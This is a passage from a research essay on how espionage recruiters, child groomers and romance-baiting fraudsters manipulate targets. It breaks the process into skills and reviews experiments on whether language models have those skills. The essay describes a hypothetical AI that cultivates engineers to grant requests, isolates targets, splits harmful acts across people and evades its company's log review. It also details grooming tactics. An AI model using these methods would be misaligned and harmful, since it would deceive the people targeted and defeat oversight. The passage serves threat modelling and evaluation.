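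Church records avoid some of these problems but have others. *The Prevalence of Sexual Grooming Behaviors in a Large Sample of Clergy* (2022) applied the model to 10,667 alleged cases of abuse in the US Catholic Church. The accused clergy often used tactics for gaining access, building trust and desensitising the child. Tactics for selecting victims and maintaining the abuse seemed less common, but the files contained limited data on both.

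The reason is probably that the dioceses, which filled in the forms from their own files, would seldom have known why a priest chose a particular child. The data come from a national inquiry that Terry and colleagues carried out, *The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors* (2004). One chapter, *Characteristics of Acts of Sexual Abuse by Catholic Priests*, shows how much missing answers affect the results. Only about half of the forms recorded whether the priest had threatened the child. Threats appear in roughly 15% of those forms, but in 7.8% of all the incidents if a blank counts as a no.

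In a follow-up using the same files, Winters and others compared victims of clergy who had one known victim with victims of clergy who had several. Both groups had experienced broadly similar tactics. Abusers may not need much practice to arrive at these methods, although some clergy with one known victim may have had others who never came forward.

### Do the stages come in order?

Researchers need chat logs to test whether grooming follows a sequence, because the logs preserve the order and timing of every message. Surveys usually record whether something happened but not when. Researchers most often test the stage model that Rachel O'Connell of the University of Central Lancashire published in *A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices* (2003).

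*Online child sexual offenders language use in real time chats* (2021), a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, lists O'Connell's stages as friendship forming, relationship forming, risk assessment, exclusivity and a sexual stage. In the first two, the abuser gets to know the child and then moves to more personal subjects. Risk assessment means finding out whether parents or other adults are watching. In the exclusivity stage, the abuser builds the child's emotional dependence before introducing sexual topics. The Sexual Grooming Model has no separate stage for assessing risk, though online abusers need to ask about the child's surroundings because they cannot see them.

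Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015), in *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders*, examined transcripts stage by stage. They used software to analyze the language and counted techniques already known from in-person and online cases, such as flattery. Some of these techniques appeared, but their order and timing seemed to differ from the in-person pattern. The researchers concluded that online grooming needs a revised model.

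Chiang and Grant (2017), in *Online grooming*, divided conversations more finely using move analysis, a method from linguistics that splits a text into segments by purpose. In seven transcripts, they identified 14 moves, including one for assessing and managing risk, and drew each conversation as a coloured map. Unlike a list of stages, a map can show the same move several times. Seven transcripts are too few to establish what is typical, though.

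Other research supports a loose order at most. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, a study of chat logs, says that the stages usually follow O'Connell's sequence, but not always. *Victims of Technology-Assisted Child Sexual Abuse*, a review of research on victims, reports that one study described a linear process and two others found it only in part.

Some online abusers hardly build a relationship at all. Kloess, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech (2019), in *Offense Processes of Online Sexual Grooming and Abuse of Children*, examined the online interactions of five offenders. Two used aspects of grooming, but the other three mostly made direct sexual approaches with none of its features.

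The process can also be fast. *Queensland police stings in online chat rooms* covers 25 investigations between June 2003 and September 2004 in which officers posed as girls aged 13 to 16. In 76% of cases, police arrested the suspect for an offence within a month of the first online contact, and in 68% the suspect had tried to arrange contact offline. The time to arrest may be much shorter than the abuse would have lasted, but it still shows that many suspects committed an offence within weeks.

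How long grooming takes depends partly on how researchers define it. Works such as *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* count one-off solicitation separately. Researchers who exclude quick, direct approaches will find that grooming is slow and relational, because only the slow, relational cases are left. If they include those approaches, they will find that the stages of grooming are often missing.

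Decoys may also distort the chat records. Chiang and Grant's transcripts came from a website that published conversations with adults pretending to be children. A decoy wants the conversation to continue and has no friend or parent who might interrupt it. No child is abused in these conversations, so the transcripts don't show how an offender keeps a victim silent afterwards.

Better surveys of young people could fill some of these gaps, but few suitable questionnaires exist. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* reviewed 218 measures of sexual violence involving technology, of which only 13 covered online grooming. Researchers had validated three of those 13. Most of the questions were about how often something had happened. *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents* lists five common strategies (deception, gifts, interest in the child's surroundings,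 sexualisation and aggression) but does not put them in order.

### Whether hindsight creates the stages

Even where the behaviours are real, the stages may come mostly from hindsight. The experts were thinking about known abusers, the survivors knew what had happened to them, and the analysts were reading transcripts of men they knew to be offenders.

Jeglic and colleagues describe three experiments on whether people can recognise grooming. In 2016, Winters and Jeglic gave 525 undergraduates a short description of an adult's behaviour with a child and told some of them that the adult had gone on to commit abuse. Those who were told overestimated how well they could have predicted it. The students did have some ability to detect grooming, since those who read about grooming behaviours put the likelihood of abuse at about 30%, compared with about 20% for those who did not. Spenard and Cash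 reported similar results from 156 students in 2022. But when Winters and Jeglic ran a different version with 393 students in 2017, the students were no more suspicious of descriptions with grooming behaviours than of those without.

These experiments show that people are bad at recognising grooming beforehand and too confident about it afterwards. The students' answers don't show whether the abuser had a plan, because a carefully hidden plan would look ordinary at the time, and so would ordinary behaviour that observers later saw as sinister.

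Survivors' accounts raise the same difficulty. *Obstacles in the Process of Dealing With Child Sexual Abuse*, an analysis of reports to Germany's national inquiry, counted behaviour as grooming only when survivors described it as manipulative, sometimes long after the event. These late judgements can still be sound, because a child may be unable to understand what an adult is doing and may see the pattern only in hindsight. But a survivor who is right about what the abuser did can still exaggerate how deliberately the abuser fitted the steps together.

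Winters and colleagues say that nobody knows whether every offender goes through all five stages of their Sexual Grooming Model, or whether the stages always come in order. A parent who abuses a child already has access and may not need to select a victim. An abuser may also build trust and desensitise the child at the same time, or return to building trust when the child resists.

This reply accounts for the counterexamples, but it also means the model predicts less. If abusers can skip, repeat and combine stages, a chat log with the stages out of order is no evidence against the model. The model is therefore more convincing as a list of tasks abusers often have to do than as a timetable. The reply also makes long-term planning look less important, because an abuser who returns to an earlier stage is reacting to the child.

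Elliott's 2017 self-regulation model, a rival to the five-step model, puts less emphasis on sequence. As Winters and colleagues describe it, the model has only two phases. In the first, the abuser builds rapport, offers incentives, lowers inhibitions and manages security, which makes it possible to desensitise the victim in the second. Winters and colleagues object that this model is hard to understand and apply. That is a reasonable objection to a model that parents and teachers have to use, but ease of use is not evidence that abuse happens in five steps.

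### Isolation, secrecy and the people around the target

A recruited spy usually has a serious crime to hide, but a groomed child has done nothing wrong, so the abuser has to give the child a reason to keep quiet. In the survey by Jeglic and colleagues, 44% of survivors said the abuser had told them not to tell anyone. About 37% said the abuser had told them they were loved or special, while 14% reported threats of abandonment, rejection or family breakdown. Affection was more common than these threats, which is in line with Burkett's view that coercion makes for poor sources.

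*Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)*, a study of disclosure among adolescents, describes two ways online abusers keep the abuse secret. One is to threaten to release sexual material the victim has sent. The other is to make the victim see the relationship as unique and in need of protection from outsiders. A victim who believes this helps conceal the relationship, without the training a case officer gives a source.

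A case officer also has less freedom than a groomer to isolate a target, because a source is useful only while keeping an ordinary job and ordinary contacts. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* reports that perpetrators often alienate young people from those they trust so that they won't be tempted to report the abuse.

Grooming research adds most to the espionage record by showing that some abusers also work to win over the people around the child. Winters and colleagues draw on McAlinden, who argued in 2006 that abusers groom families and institutions as well as children, and also groom themselves by justifying or denying what they are doing. Winning a carer's trust makes the child easier to reach and the abuse less likely to be discovered. Survivors who reported to the German inquiry also described manipulation of the people around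 them. Bravehearts' *Understanding Grooming* (2025), a briefing by an Australian child protection charity, refers to a "protective bubble" around the abuser that discourages others from stepping in. The recruitment cycle has no equivalent step, and in espionage cases a target's colleagues and relatives appear mostly as people who might notice something.

Almost all of this evidence comes from in-person abuse. Online groomers who ask whether a parent is watching seem to be trying to avoid the adults around the child, and in chats with decoys there is no real family to win over. So it is unclear how far an operator who works only by text could influence a target's surroundings, or how often it would need to.

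In the survey by Jeglic and colleagues, 25% of survivors said that the abuser had manipulated their family to gain access, compared with 8% of the other group. About 30% of survivors reported being separated from friends and family. Some of the others may not have noticed these tactics as children, but unless most of them missed them, each tactic is common but not necessary for abuse.

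## The skills the stages require

A case officer, an abuser and a fraudster want different things from their targets, but they face many of the same problems. One way to derive the skills from their stages is to ask what must be true before each stage can begin and what the operator must do to make it true. Tasks with the same purpose count as one skill even if the methods differ. For example, a diplomat's post and a fraudster's invented photograph both give the target a reason to accept contact. Nine skills belong to particular stages.

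| Skill | Espionage recruitment | Grooming | Romance baiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Spotting someone near the information | Choosing a child with unmet needs or little supervision | Working through a supply of names |
| Assessing motives and vulnerabilities | Assessing access, wants and suitability | Learning what the child lacks and who is watching | Learning what the victim hopes for and can pay |
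| Credible identity and reason for contact | Official or business cover | Often a real role, such as coach or relative | An invented person |
| Rapport | Developing, from associate to confidant | Trust development | Weeks of affectionate messages |
| Isolation and secrecy | Secrecy only, since the source must keep an ordinary life | Separation from friends and family, and a reason to keep quiet | Private messages that outsiders don't see |
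| Incremental commitment | From harmless information to secrets | Desensitisation | From a small investment to a large one |
| Decisive request | Recruiting | None: the abuser acts | The large transfer |
| Handling | Training, tasking and reassuring the source | Post-abuse maintenance | Early "profits" that keep the victim paying |
| Hand-over or exit | A new officer, or the end of contact | No standard stage | Senior staff take over, and contact later ends |

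Every stage also requires four more skills: reading reactions, remembering and staying consistent, planning over weeks, and avoiding discovery. Stage models describe what changes from one stage to the next, so they tend to leave these skills out. The three abilities that Dassanayake and colleagues propose are nearly all general skills like these.

### What each skill is for

Target selection means finding a person who can do what the operator wants. An operator who is bad at it may win the complete loyalty of someone who can't help. A test could give a model fictional staff profiles and measure whether it identifies the people with the relevant access about as often as experienced recruiters do.

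Assessment means working out what would persuade a particular person and what would put them off. The OSS wanted its recruiters to have full information about someone before approaching them because, as Burkett records, it thought a single bad source could endanger a whole organisation. Without assessment, an operator may offer the wrong incentive, such as money to someone motivated by ideals. Researchers could test this skill by having a model talk to a volunteer and then predict the volunteer's answers to questions about their own priorities. They could compare the model's accuracy with that of the volunteer's friend or colleague.

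A credible identity and reason for contact keep the target from ending the conversation at once. Most CIA cover stories give the officer an air of authority through either an official post or apparent success in business. The identity can also be real, as when a coach abuses a child on his team. A model would pass a test of this skill if volunteers who knew that some of their contacts were false could not identify the false ones, even after checking.

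Rapport keeps the target coming back and talking frankly. Without it, contact usually lapses before the operator has asked for anything. A friendly transcript is poor evidence of rapport, since people can be polite without it. Better evidence would be volunteers choosing to return when they were free to stop, or confiding things they had not told other partners.

Isolation removes people who might give the target a second opinion, and secrecy keeps the remaining ones from learning about the relationship. When both fail, a friend finds out and warns the target. Researchers can't ethically separate volunteers from their friends, so they would have to test these skills on simulated targets and see whether those targets kept things from simulated confidants. Success in a simulation would be only weak evidence about real people.

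In the decisive request, the operator asks the target to act. An operator who never makes it, or makes it badly, may have a friendship but gets no secrets. A test of this skill should count what people do, because agreeing takes less effort than acting. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* covers a tactic Burkett recommends to case officers, which is to make a large request and then drop it for a smaller one. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the tactic's correlation with saying yes was 0.14 across 89 comparisons, while its correlation with acting was only 0.08 across 53.

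Handling has unusually clear success criteria because Burkett lists signs of an officer's influence over a source. They include whether the source is honest about where his reports come from, puts some subjects off limits, knowingly supplies material that would get him into trouble, and follows instructions on collecting information and travelling to meetings. Bad handling produces sources who burn out, invent things or confess. A harmless test of handling would be to see whether volunteers keep up a dull task for several weeks and admit their mistakes.

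A hand-over succeeds if the target cooperates as much with the new officer as with the old one. Otherwise the operation ends when the first officer's posting does. Hand-overs may be more frequent for a language model than for a person, since a software update, or a new conversation without memory of the last one, can amount to a change of officer. Exit succeeds if the target stays quiet after contact stops.

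Reading reactions means noticing interest, reluctance or suspicion early enough to change course. An operator without this skill keeps pushing while the target is deciding whether to report the contact. Researchers could plant signs of these reactions in conversations and test which ones a model detects. They should count false alarms as well as misses, because an operator who wrongly sees suspicion will hold back requests that the target might have accepted.

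Human professionals keep written records rather than rely on memory. Burkett says that for every hour on the street, a case officer spends many more writing up the last meeting, preparing for the next and reviewing cases. An operator who forgets details will eventually contradict a cover story, or ask after a parent who the target has already said is dead. A test would therefore have to run over many sessions and check whether the model contradicts itself and whether it recalls what the other person said.

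Planning lets an operator pursue a distant goal by passing up small gains and recovering from setbacks. Without it, an operator may make a request too soon, or cultivate someone and gain nothing from it. A suitable test is a simulated task in which early choices limit later ones and feedback comes late. However, some sequences that look planned may be habits. Winters and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that abusers can follow familiar scripts for offending without being consciously aware of it.

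Avoiding discovery means escaping the notice of colleagues, relatives and investigators and, for a model, the company that can read its logs. Discovery can end every operation the operator is running, while most other failures of skill lose only one target. To test this skill, reviewers could search a mixture of ordinary and manipulative transcripts, and the model would succeed if they identified the manipulative ones no better than chance.

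### Small requests and large betrayals

Incremental commitment has the most experimental research behind it, and both the recruitment cycle and the Sexual Grooming Model rely on it. An operator without this skill has to make a large request without first making smaller ones. A fair test randomly assigns people to receive either a small request followed by a large one or the large one alone. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first such experiments in 1966 and named the effect "foot-in-the-door".

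In their first experiment, they telephoned housewives and asked them to let several men into their homes to list and classify every household product. Only 22% of women who had no earlier contact agreed. Other women first answered a few questions about the soap they used, and 53% of them agreed to the visit a few days later. Two more groups helped to rule out familiarity alone as the reason. Among women who had agreed to an interview that then did not take place, 33% agreed to the visit, as did 28% of women who had only heard about the organisation.

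The second experiment came closer to espionage, because two weeks passed between the requests and a different, apparently unconnected person made the second one. That request was to put a large, obstructive billboard urging careful driving in the householder's front yard. About 17% of householders who received only this request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Even among people whose first favour was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47% agreed.

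Freedman and Fraser thought that people who do a small favour without pressure come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things, so a larger request fits their new self-image. The psychologist Dolinski found in two studies that people normally face several requests a day and turn some of them down. He therefore finds it odd that answering questions about soap, the small favour in Freedman and Fraser's experiment, should have a lasting effect on their self-image despite all the other requests. His objection counts against the explanation, but it leaves open whether a small favour makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

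Later research has made the effect look much smaller. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all the people in an experiment agreed, that would mean about 58.5% of those who had a small request first and 41.5% of the rest. Expressed as correlations, the largest differences in Freedman and Fraser's first and second experiments were roughly 0.3 and 0.6.

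Direct replications have been less successful. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports repeats of the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 the effect was not statistically significant in either country. A non-significant result can hide a small effect, but the researchers note that nobody has since obtained one as large as the original. The door-in-the-face technique has replicated better. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* reports that a team repeated the classic experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern as 45 years earlier.

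When foot-in-the-door works matters as much as how large its effect is. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found that it requires a prosocial topic, such as charity or road safety. A case officer can try to meet that condition by saying that sharing information is good for both countries, as Burkett suggests, but a request for money to invest is hardly prosocial. The effect also depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

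A 1979 experiment by Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir found that offering money for a small favour can remove the foot-in-the-door effect. They telephoned people to ask for a five-minute talk about pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who had not been offered money, 64% agreed, compared with 33% of those who had and 45% of people who got only the second request. People who can explain a favour by the money apparently don't change their view of themselves. This counts against explaining the online job adverts by foot-in-the-door, because those recruiters pay for the first report. Romance baiters also offer an incentive when they let victims withdraw early profits.

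Foot-in-the-door may not work on young children. In a 1987 experiment by Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues, children first gave up a toy coupon for the poor and later chose between playing and doing a dull job for sick children. The earlier gift made no difference to five- and six-year-olds and had a clear effect only on ten- and eleven-year-olds. If that is right, gradually desensitising a small child must work mainly in other ways, such as by making the contact seem normal.

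The foot-in-the-door effect seems to weaken little with a delay or a change of operator. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found that its size was unrelated to the delay between requests. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the larger request either immediately or two days later, through either the same person or someone new. People were more likely to agree than a control group in three of the four combinations. But the researchers made the larger request only to people who had already granted the small one, and those people may have been slightly more obliging than the control group to begin with.

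All of these requests were legal. When the act is wrong, small steps may even be less effective than one large one. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes an experiment in which Nils Köbis and colleagues had 86 students play the head of a construction company competing for contracts. Some could invite an official to a banquet and later offer him a private holiday, a more serious bribe. Others could offer the holiday at once, and their odds of offering it were 4.82 times higher. This result may not apply to espionage. Köbis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* that people may be especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when the decisions come in quick succession, and a case officer leaves weeks between them.

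Other evidence favours gradual change. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites work by Welsh and colleagues suggesting that gradual change makes it easier for people to persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply (moral disengagement). In four other experiments, people were more willing to accept someone else's misconduct if it worsened in small steps. Those experiments studied onlookers, so they may do more to explain how an operation escapes notice than why the target goes along with it.

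Effects this small could explain a large betrayal if they multiplied over many requests, but the classic experiments used only two requests and give no reason to think that they do. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would give a secret to a stranger who simply asked. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.87, so one earlier favour would raise the figure to just under two in a thousand. If ten earlier favours each multiplied the odds by the same amount, the figure would reach about one in three, which would be enough to explain a good deal of espionage.

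Small steps probably matter more for what they reveal and what they lead to than for any change in self-image. A series of requests also lets the officer drop anyone who refuses a small one. Some of those who agree every time might have agreed to the large request without the small ones.

The steps also change the target's real situation. Someone who has handed over one restricted document has already committed an offence and can't undo it by stopping, whereas a householder can always refuse a billboard. Burkett thinks that people who have invested and sacrificed a great deal for their beliefs go to great lengths to keep them. He uses this idea and social proof to explain why Penkovsky kept spying when the Soviet authorities were clearly closing in. Petition experiments involve far less commitment, so their results could understate the effect of large sacrifices, and they don't show by how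 much.

### Which skills an operator can do without

A skill is necessary if every known way to reach the goal requires it, replaceable if something else can serve the same purpose, and process-specific if only some kinds of operation need it. The operator's notes, software and helpers count as part of the operator.

| Skill | Class | What can replace it, or when it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Replaceable | Volunteers, or adverts that attract applicants |
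| Assessing motives and vulnerabilities | Replaceable | Approaching many people |
| Credible identity and reason for contact | Necessary | A real identity works as well as a false one |
| Rapport | Replaceable | Pay, or an existing relationship |
| Isolation and secrecy | Process-specific | Isolation matters most in grooming, secrecy wherever others could intervene |
| Incremental commitment | Replaceable | A willing target, or a direct approach |
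| Decisive request | Replaceable | The target's own offer |
| Handling | Process-specific | Matters when the goal takes repeated acts |
| Hand-over or exit | Process-specific | Matters when the operation outlasts the operator, or silence must outlast contact |
| Reading reactions | Necessary | A modest level may be enough |
| Remembering and staying consistent | Necessary | Notes or software can do the remembering |
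| Planning over weeks | Replaceable | Habit, or a plan that someone else supplies |
| Avoiding discovery | Necessary | Only until the operator reaches the goal |

Three of the four necessary skills are used at every stage, and none of the three has its own stage in the recruitment cycle. Calling a skill necessary does not specify how good an operator has to be at it. Ames went unpunished for years despite his expensive house and car, so even avoiding discovery may take little skill when the people watching are inattentive.

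When a spy volunteers, as Ames did, the recruiter doesn't have to select a target or make the decisive request. Similarly, Winters and colleagues point out that a job or voluntary post with children lets an abuser reach them without first winning over the family.

An operator who is poor at assessing targets can compensate by approaching more people. If each approach succeeds with probability p, and the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one of n people agrees is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a thousand approaches give a 63% chance of at least one success. But some of the people approached will report it. If one in a hundred does, the chance that a thousand approaches produce no report is less than one in 20,000. A fraud gang can tolerate reports because victims elsewhere may never hear of them, but an operator trying to reach the few engineers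 who control one system can't, because those engineers probably talk to each other.

A human partner can take over whole stages, so a model used by a fraud gang may not need every skill the operation requires. A model pursuing its own aim can do without a replaceable skill only if a replacement is available.

### Routes that human operators do not have

The list is based on human cases, and an AI system might influence someone in ways no case officer could. A model that already helps a company's staff has a true identity and an ongoing reason to talk to them, and it may not need to befriend them either. No stage of the cycle describes the slow scenario that Dassanayake and colleagues sketch, in which the model earns credibility through useful help and the engineer who finally grants a request would not feel recruited.

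Scale could change the process too, because copies of one model can talk to thousands of people at once. A model that seems to be patiently cultivating one target could be searching for a recruit among many. It might also divide the harmful act among people who each do something innocent, so that it never asks anyone to betray anybody. These possibilities come from reasoning about what models are, rather than from cases like those of Ames or Popov, and some may prove impractical. For instance, a search across thousands of conversations is easier to detect than a single friendship because the company has access to the logs.

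Defining skills by function partly answers the objection, since "a credible reason for contact" covers an office assistant as well as a false diplomat. But the list still assumes one target and a relationship that develops. An AI that manipulated people without either might not need most of the listed skills, so a model that scored badly on all of them could still be dangerous. The objection therefore undermines using the list for reassurance more than using it to find weaknesses, and it is a good reason to test outcomes as well as skills.

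### Skills in combination

Separate test scores for each stage may also fail to predict success across a whole recruitment, because the stages clearly aren't independent. A target who likes the operator may excuse a contradiction that would have alarmed a stranger, so good rapport can make up for poor memory. An early mistake can make every later request look suspicious. Multiplying the scores ignores these effects, so an operator who succeeds at each of nine stages 90% of the time won't necessarily get through all nine in about 39% of attempts.

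Skills can also interfere with each other. A plan may call for a request today when the target's hesitation is a reason to wait, and an operator who is good at both planning and reading reactions still has to decide whether to ask or wait. Testing either skill alone does not measure that judgement. The experiment by Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir measured a small example of this interference. Payment and starting with a small favour are both ordinary ways to get cooperation, but combining them left people less willing to help than those who had not been approached before.

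Testing skills separately can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to manipulate. A model that scores reasonably well on every skill may fail to combine them, and one with an obvious weakness may still succeed because the target or another skill makes up for it. Researchers could learn more by having people run a harmless version of the whole process and letting the model take over one stage, then two, then several. If results fell sharply only when the model handled two particular stages together, the problem would be in combining them, which separate tests would have missed.

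## Experiments that test language models on one skill at a time

Most controlled experiments on AI manipulation test one skill in a session of less than an hour. Google DeepMind helped to establish this approach in 2024, when Mary Phuong and colleagues tested early Gemini models separately for persuasion, deception and other potentially dangerous abilities. Later experiments are larger and use stronger models, but they cover the 13 skills unevenly. Thousands of people have taken part in tests of persuasion, while there is much less evidence on skills that take weeks to show, such as handling.

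### Finding a target and learning what they want

People often describe their job online under their real name but complain about it anonymously. An operator who could connect the two would learn what someone has access to and what they are unhappy about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents, which are models that can search the web and act on what they find, can identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

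The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who were not anonymous because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to turn each user's posts into a profile without names, handles or personal links. Starting from these profiles, the agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. It declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

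The researchers point out that these users were probably easier to find than most, because people who link to their own LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agents identified between 25% and 52%. The researchers also tried 33 transcripts of interviews with scientists about their work, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seemed to be right about nine of the scientists and wrong about two, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

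The experiment had no human comparison group, but Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take an investigator hours. They think the danger comes more from lower cost than from greater insight, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. They credit Staab and colleagues with the same observation in earlier work on inferring personal details from text. Cheap searches may be very valuable to a fraud gang, but they matter less to an operator interested in six particular engineers, because the operator could spend a day on each.

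Matching anonymous posts to a name is also only part of target selection. A recruiter starts with a need, such as access to a particular server, and has to decide who could meet it and might be willing to. The experiment did not test that decision, because the agent started with a profile and looked for the person it described. A model that works inside a company might choose targets more easily than an outsider would, because employees tell it what they are working on.

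Research on assessing people has concentrated on personality, usually the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers compare a model's estimate, based on something a person wrote or said, with that person's score on a questionnaire. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook posts. Their estimates had correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with the questionnaire scores. A study by Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.3 would place a person on the correct side of the average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

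Piastra and Catellani also found that the model's confidence in its estimates was a poor guide to their accuracy. This may be a more serious weakness for an operator than the errors themselves, because an officer who knows he is unsure can ask another question.

*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) tested models on transcripts of real interviews, which ought to reveal more than Facebook posts, and found that most methods' estimates of personality showed only limited agreement with validated scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a more favourable result, in which GPT-4's predictions of how people would answer a personality questionnaire agreed well with their actual answers. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from old models.

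Personality is also a poor substitute for what a recruiter needs to know. A case officer could have correctly judged Popov to be an extravert without knowing that he was supporting a mistress. It is also unclear how much a good assessment adds to persuasion, and Akbulut and colleagues point to conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, but Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that personalisation had only small effects.

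### Passing as a person

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 of these games, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Judges talked to both partners at once for up to five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

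These results depended heavily on the models' instructions. The researchers had told the two successful models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. A fraud gang can write a persona in a paragraph, but a model with its own aim would have to invent one or work openly as an AI.

In 61% of games the judge made small talk, such as asking about the other person's day or job. Judges were more accurate when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Targets who have no reason to suspect a machine are even less likely to try these tactics, so a Turing test may be harder in this respect than passing as a person in ordinary life.

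In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, however, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the results could differ because of the model, the rules or both.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, though, the result is also compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong. If the result holds up in larger tests, it will matter most to gangs whose workers do not speak their victims' language.

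It is much easier for a model to pass as human than to pass as a particular person. A false consultancy or a romance baiter's invented life has to hold up under questions for weeks. A judge in a five-minute chat has no chance to call an employer or notice that a childhood story has changed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can get past the first few messages, but weak evidence that it could maintain a cover story against someone who checks.

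### Feeling close to a model

Psychologists use the Fast Friends Procedure to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people answer increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a 15-minute text version with 492 university students, most of them recruited in Germany. The students thought their partner was replying live, but six people and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partners' answers beforehand. Afterwards, each student showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

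In emotional exchanges with partners they believed were human, students felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85 on the nine-point scale. With small-talk questions, the real people scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's characters revealed more about themselves in the emotional exchanges, and students tended to feel closer to partners who revealed more. People may hold back because confiding in a stranger is risky, but that risk did not apply to the model, whose characters' memories were invented.

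The researchers told some students that their partner was an AI, which was true for only about half of them. Closeness averaged 3.72 among students told they had an AI partner and 4.17 among those told their partner was human. Answers averaged 182 words to a supposed AI and 198 to a supposed human. Students who believed they were talking to an AI still felt about a point closer to it by the end of the exchange. The label weakened rapport but did not prevent it, which is relevant to an office assistant that everyone knows to be an AI.

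The human partners in this experiment were not much like recruiters. They had written their answers in a laboratory, with instructions to spend at most 90 seconds on each, and nobody had asked them to win anyone over. Neither they nor the AI could respond to anything the student wrote, yet the students came to feel closer to both. The first stage of rapport may therefore need no skill at reading the other person.

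Participants give up nothing by choosing a picture of overlapping circles, but a recruiter needs to know what the target would do for the relationship. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money. However, 47% of participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation for a useful comparison, so the researchers dropped the game from their analysis.

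Live conversations also provide some evidence of rapport. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers, though those who had just been persuaded to donate may have rated everything about their partner more generously. Neither experiment shows whether people would choose to come back for another conversation. Measuring that requires a longer test, such as the seven-day comparison by Gressel and colleagues.

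### Isolation and small steps

There is very little experimental evidence on isolation because any test of it raises ethical problems. The closest evidence comes from public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, who had a second model search the messages of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for eight manipulative tactics. Two of these, disparaging other people and making the target doubt their surroundings, resemble what an operator does to isolate a target. Participants who encountered either tactic were more likely to change their beliefs in the direction the model was promoting. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

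These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the change. The researchers also ran many comparisons without adjusting for the number, so some findings are likely due to chance. And coming to distrust the other side in a policy debate is a much smaller change than ceasing to confide in a friend.

There is even less evidence on incremental commitment. There appears to be no published experiment in which a model leads real people from small requests to larger ones while a comparison group receives only the last request. The gap is surprising because such an experiment would be inexpensive and could be harmless. Freedman and Fraser tested the technique by telephone in 1966. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) includes a rerun of their experiment with simulated people as the targets. The rerun tests whether AI systems give way to requests as humans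 do, but not whether a model could make the requests skilfully.

Two experiments bear on the question but don't answer it. After the donation conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about seven ways their partner might have encouraged them to give, including escalating commitment. The AI scored 12.6 points higher than the fundraisers on escalating commitment. But it scored higher on all 14 questions in the set, and the researchers note that this may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

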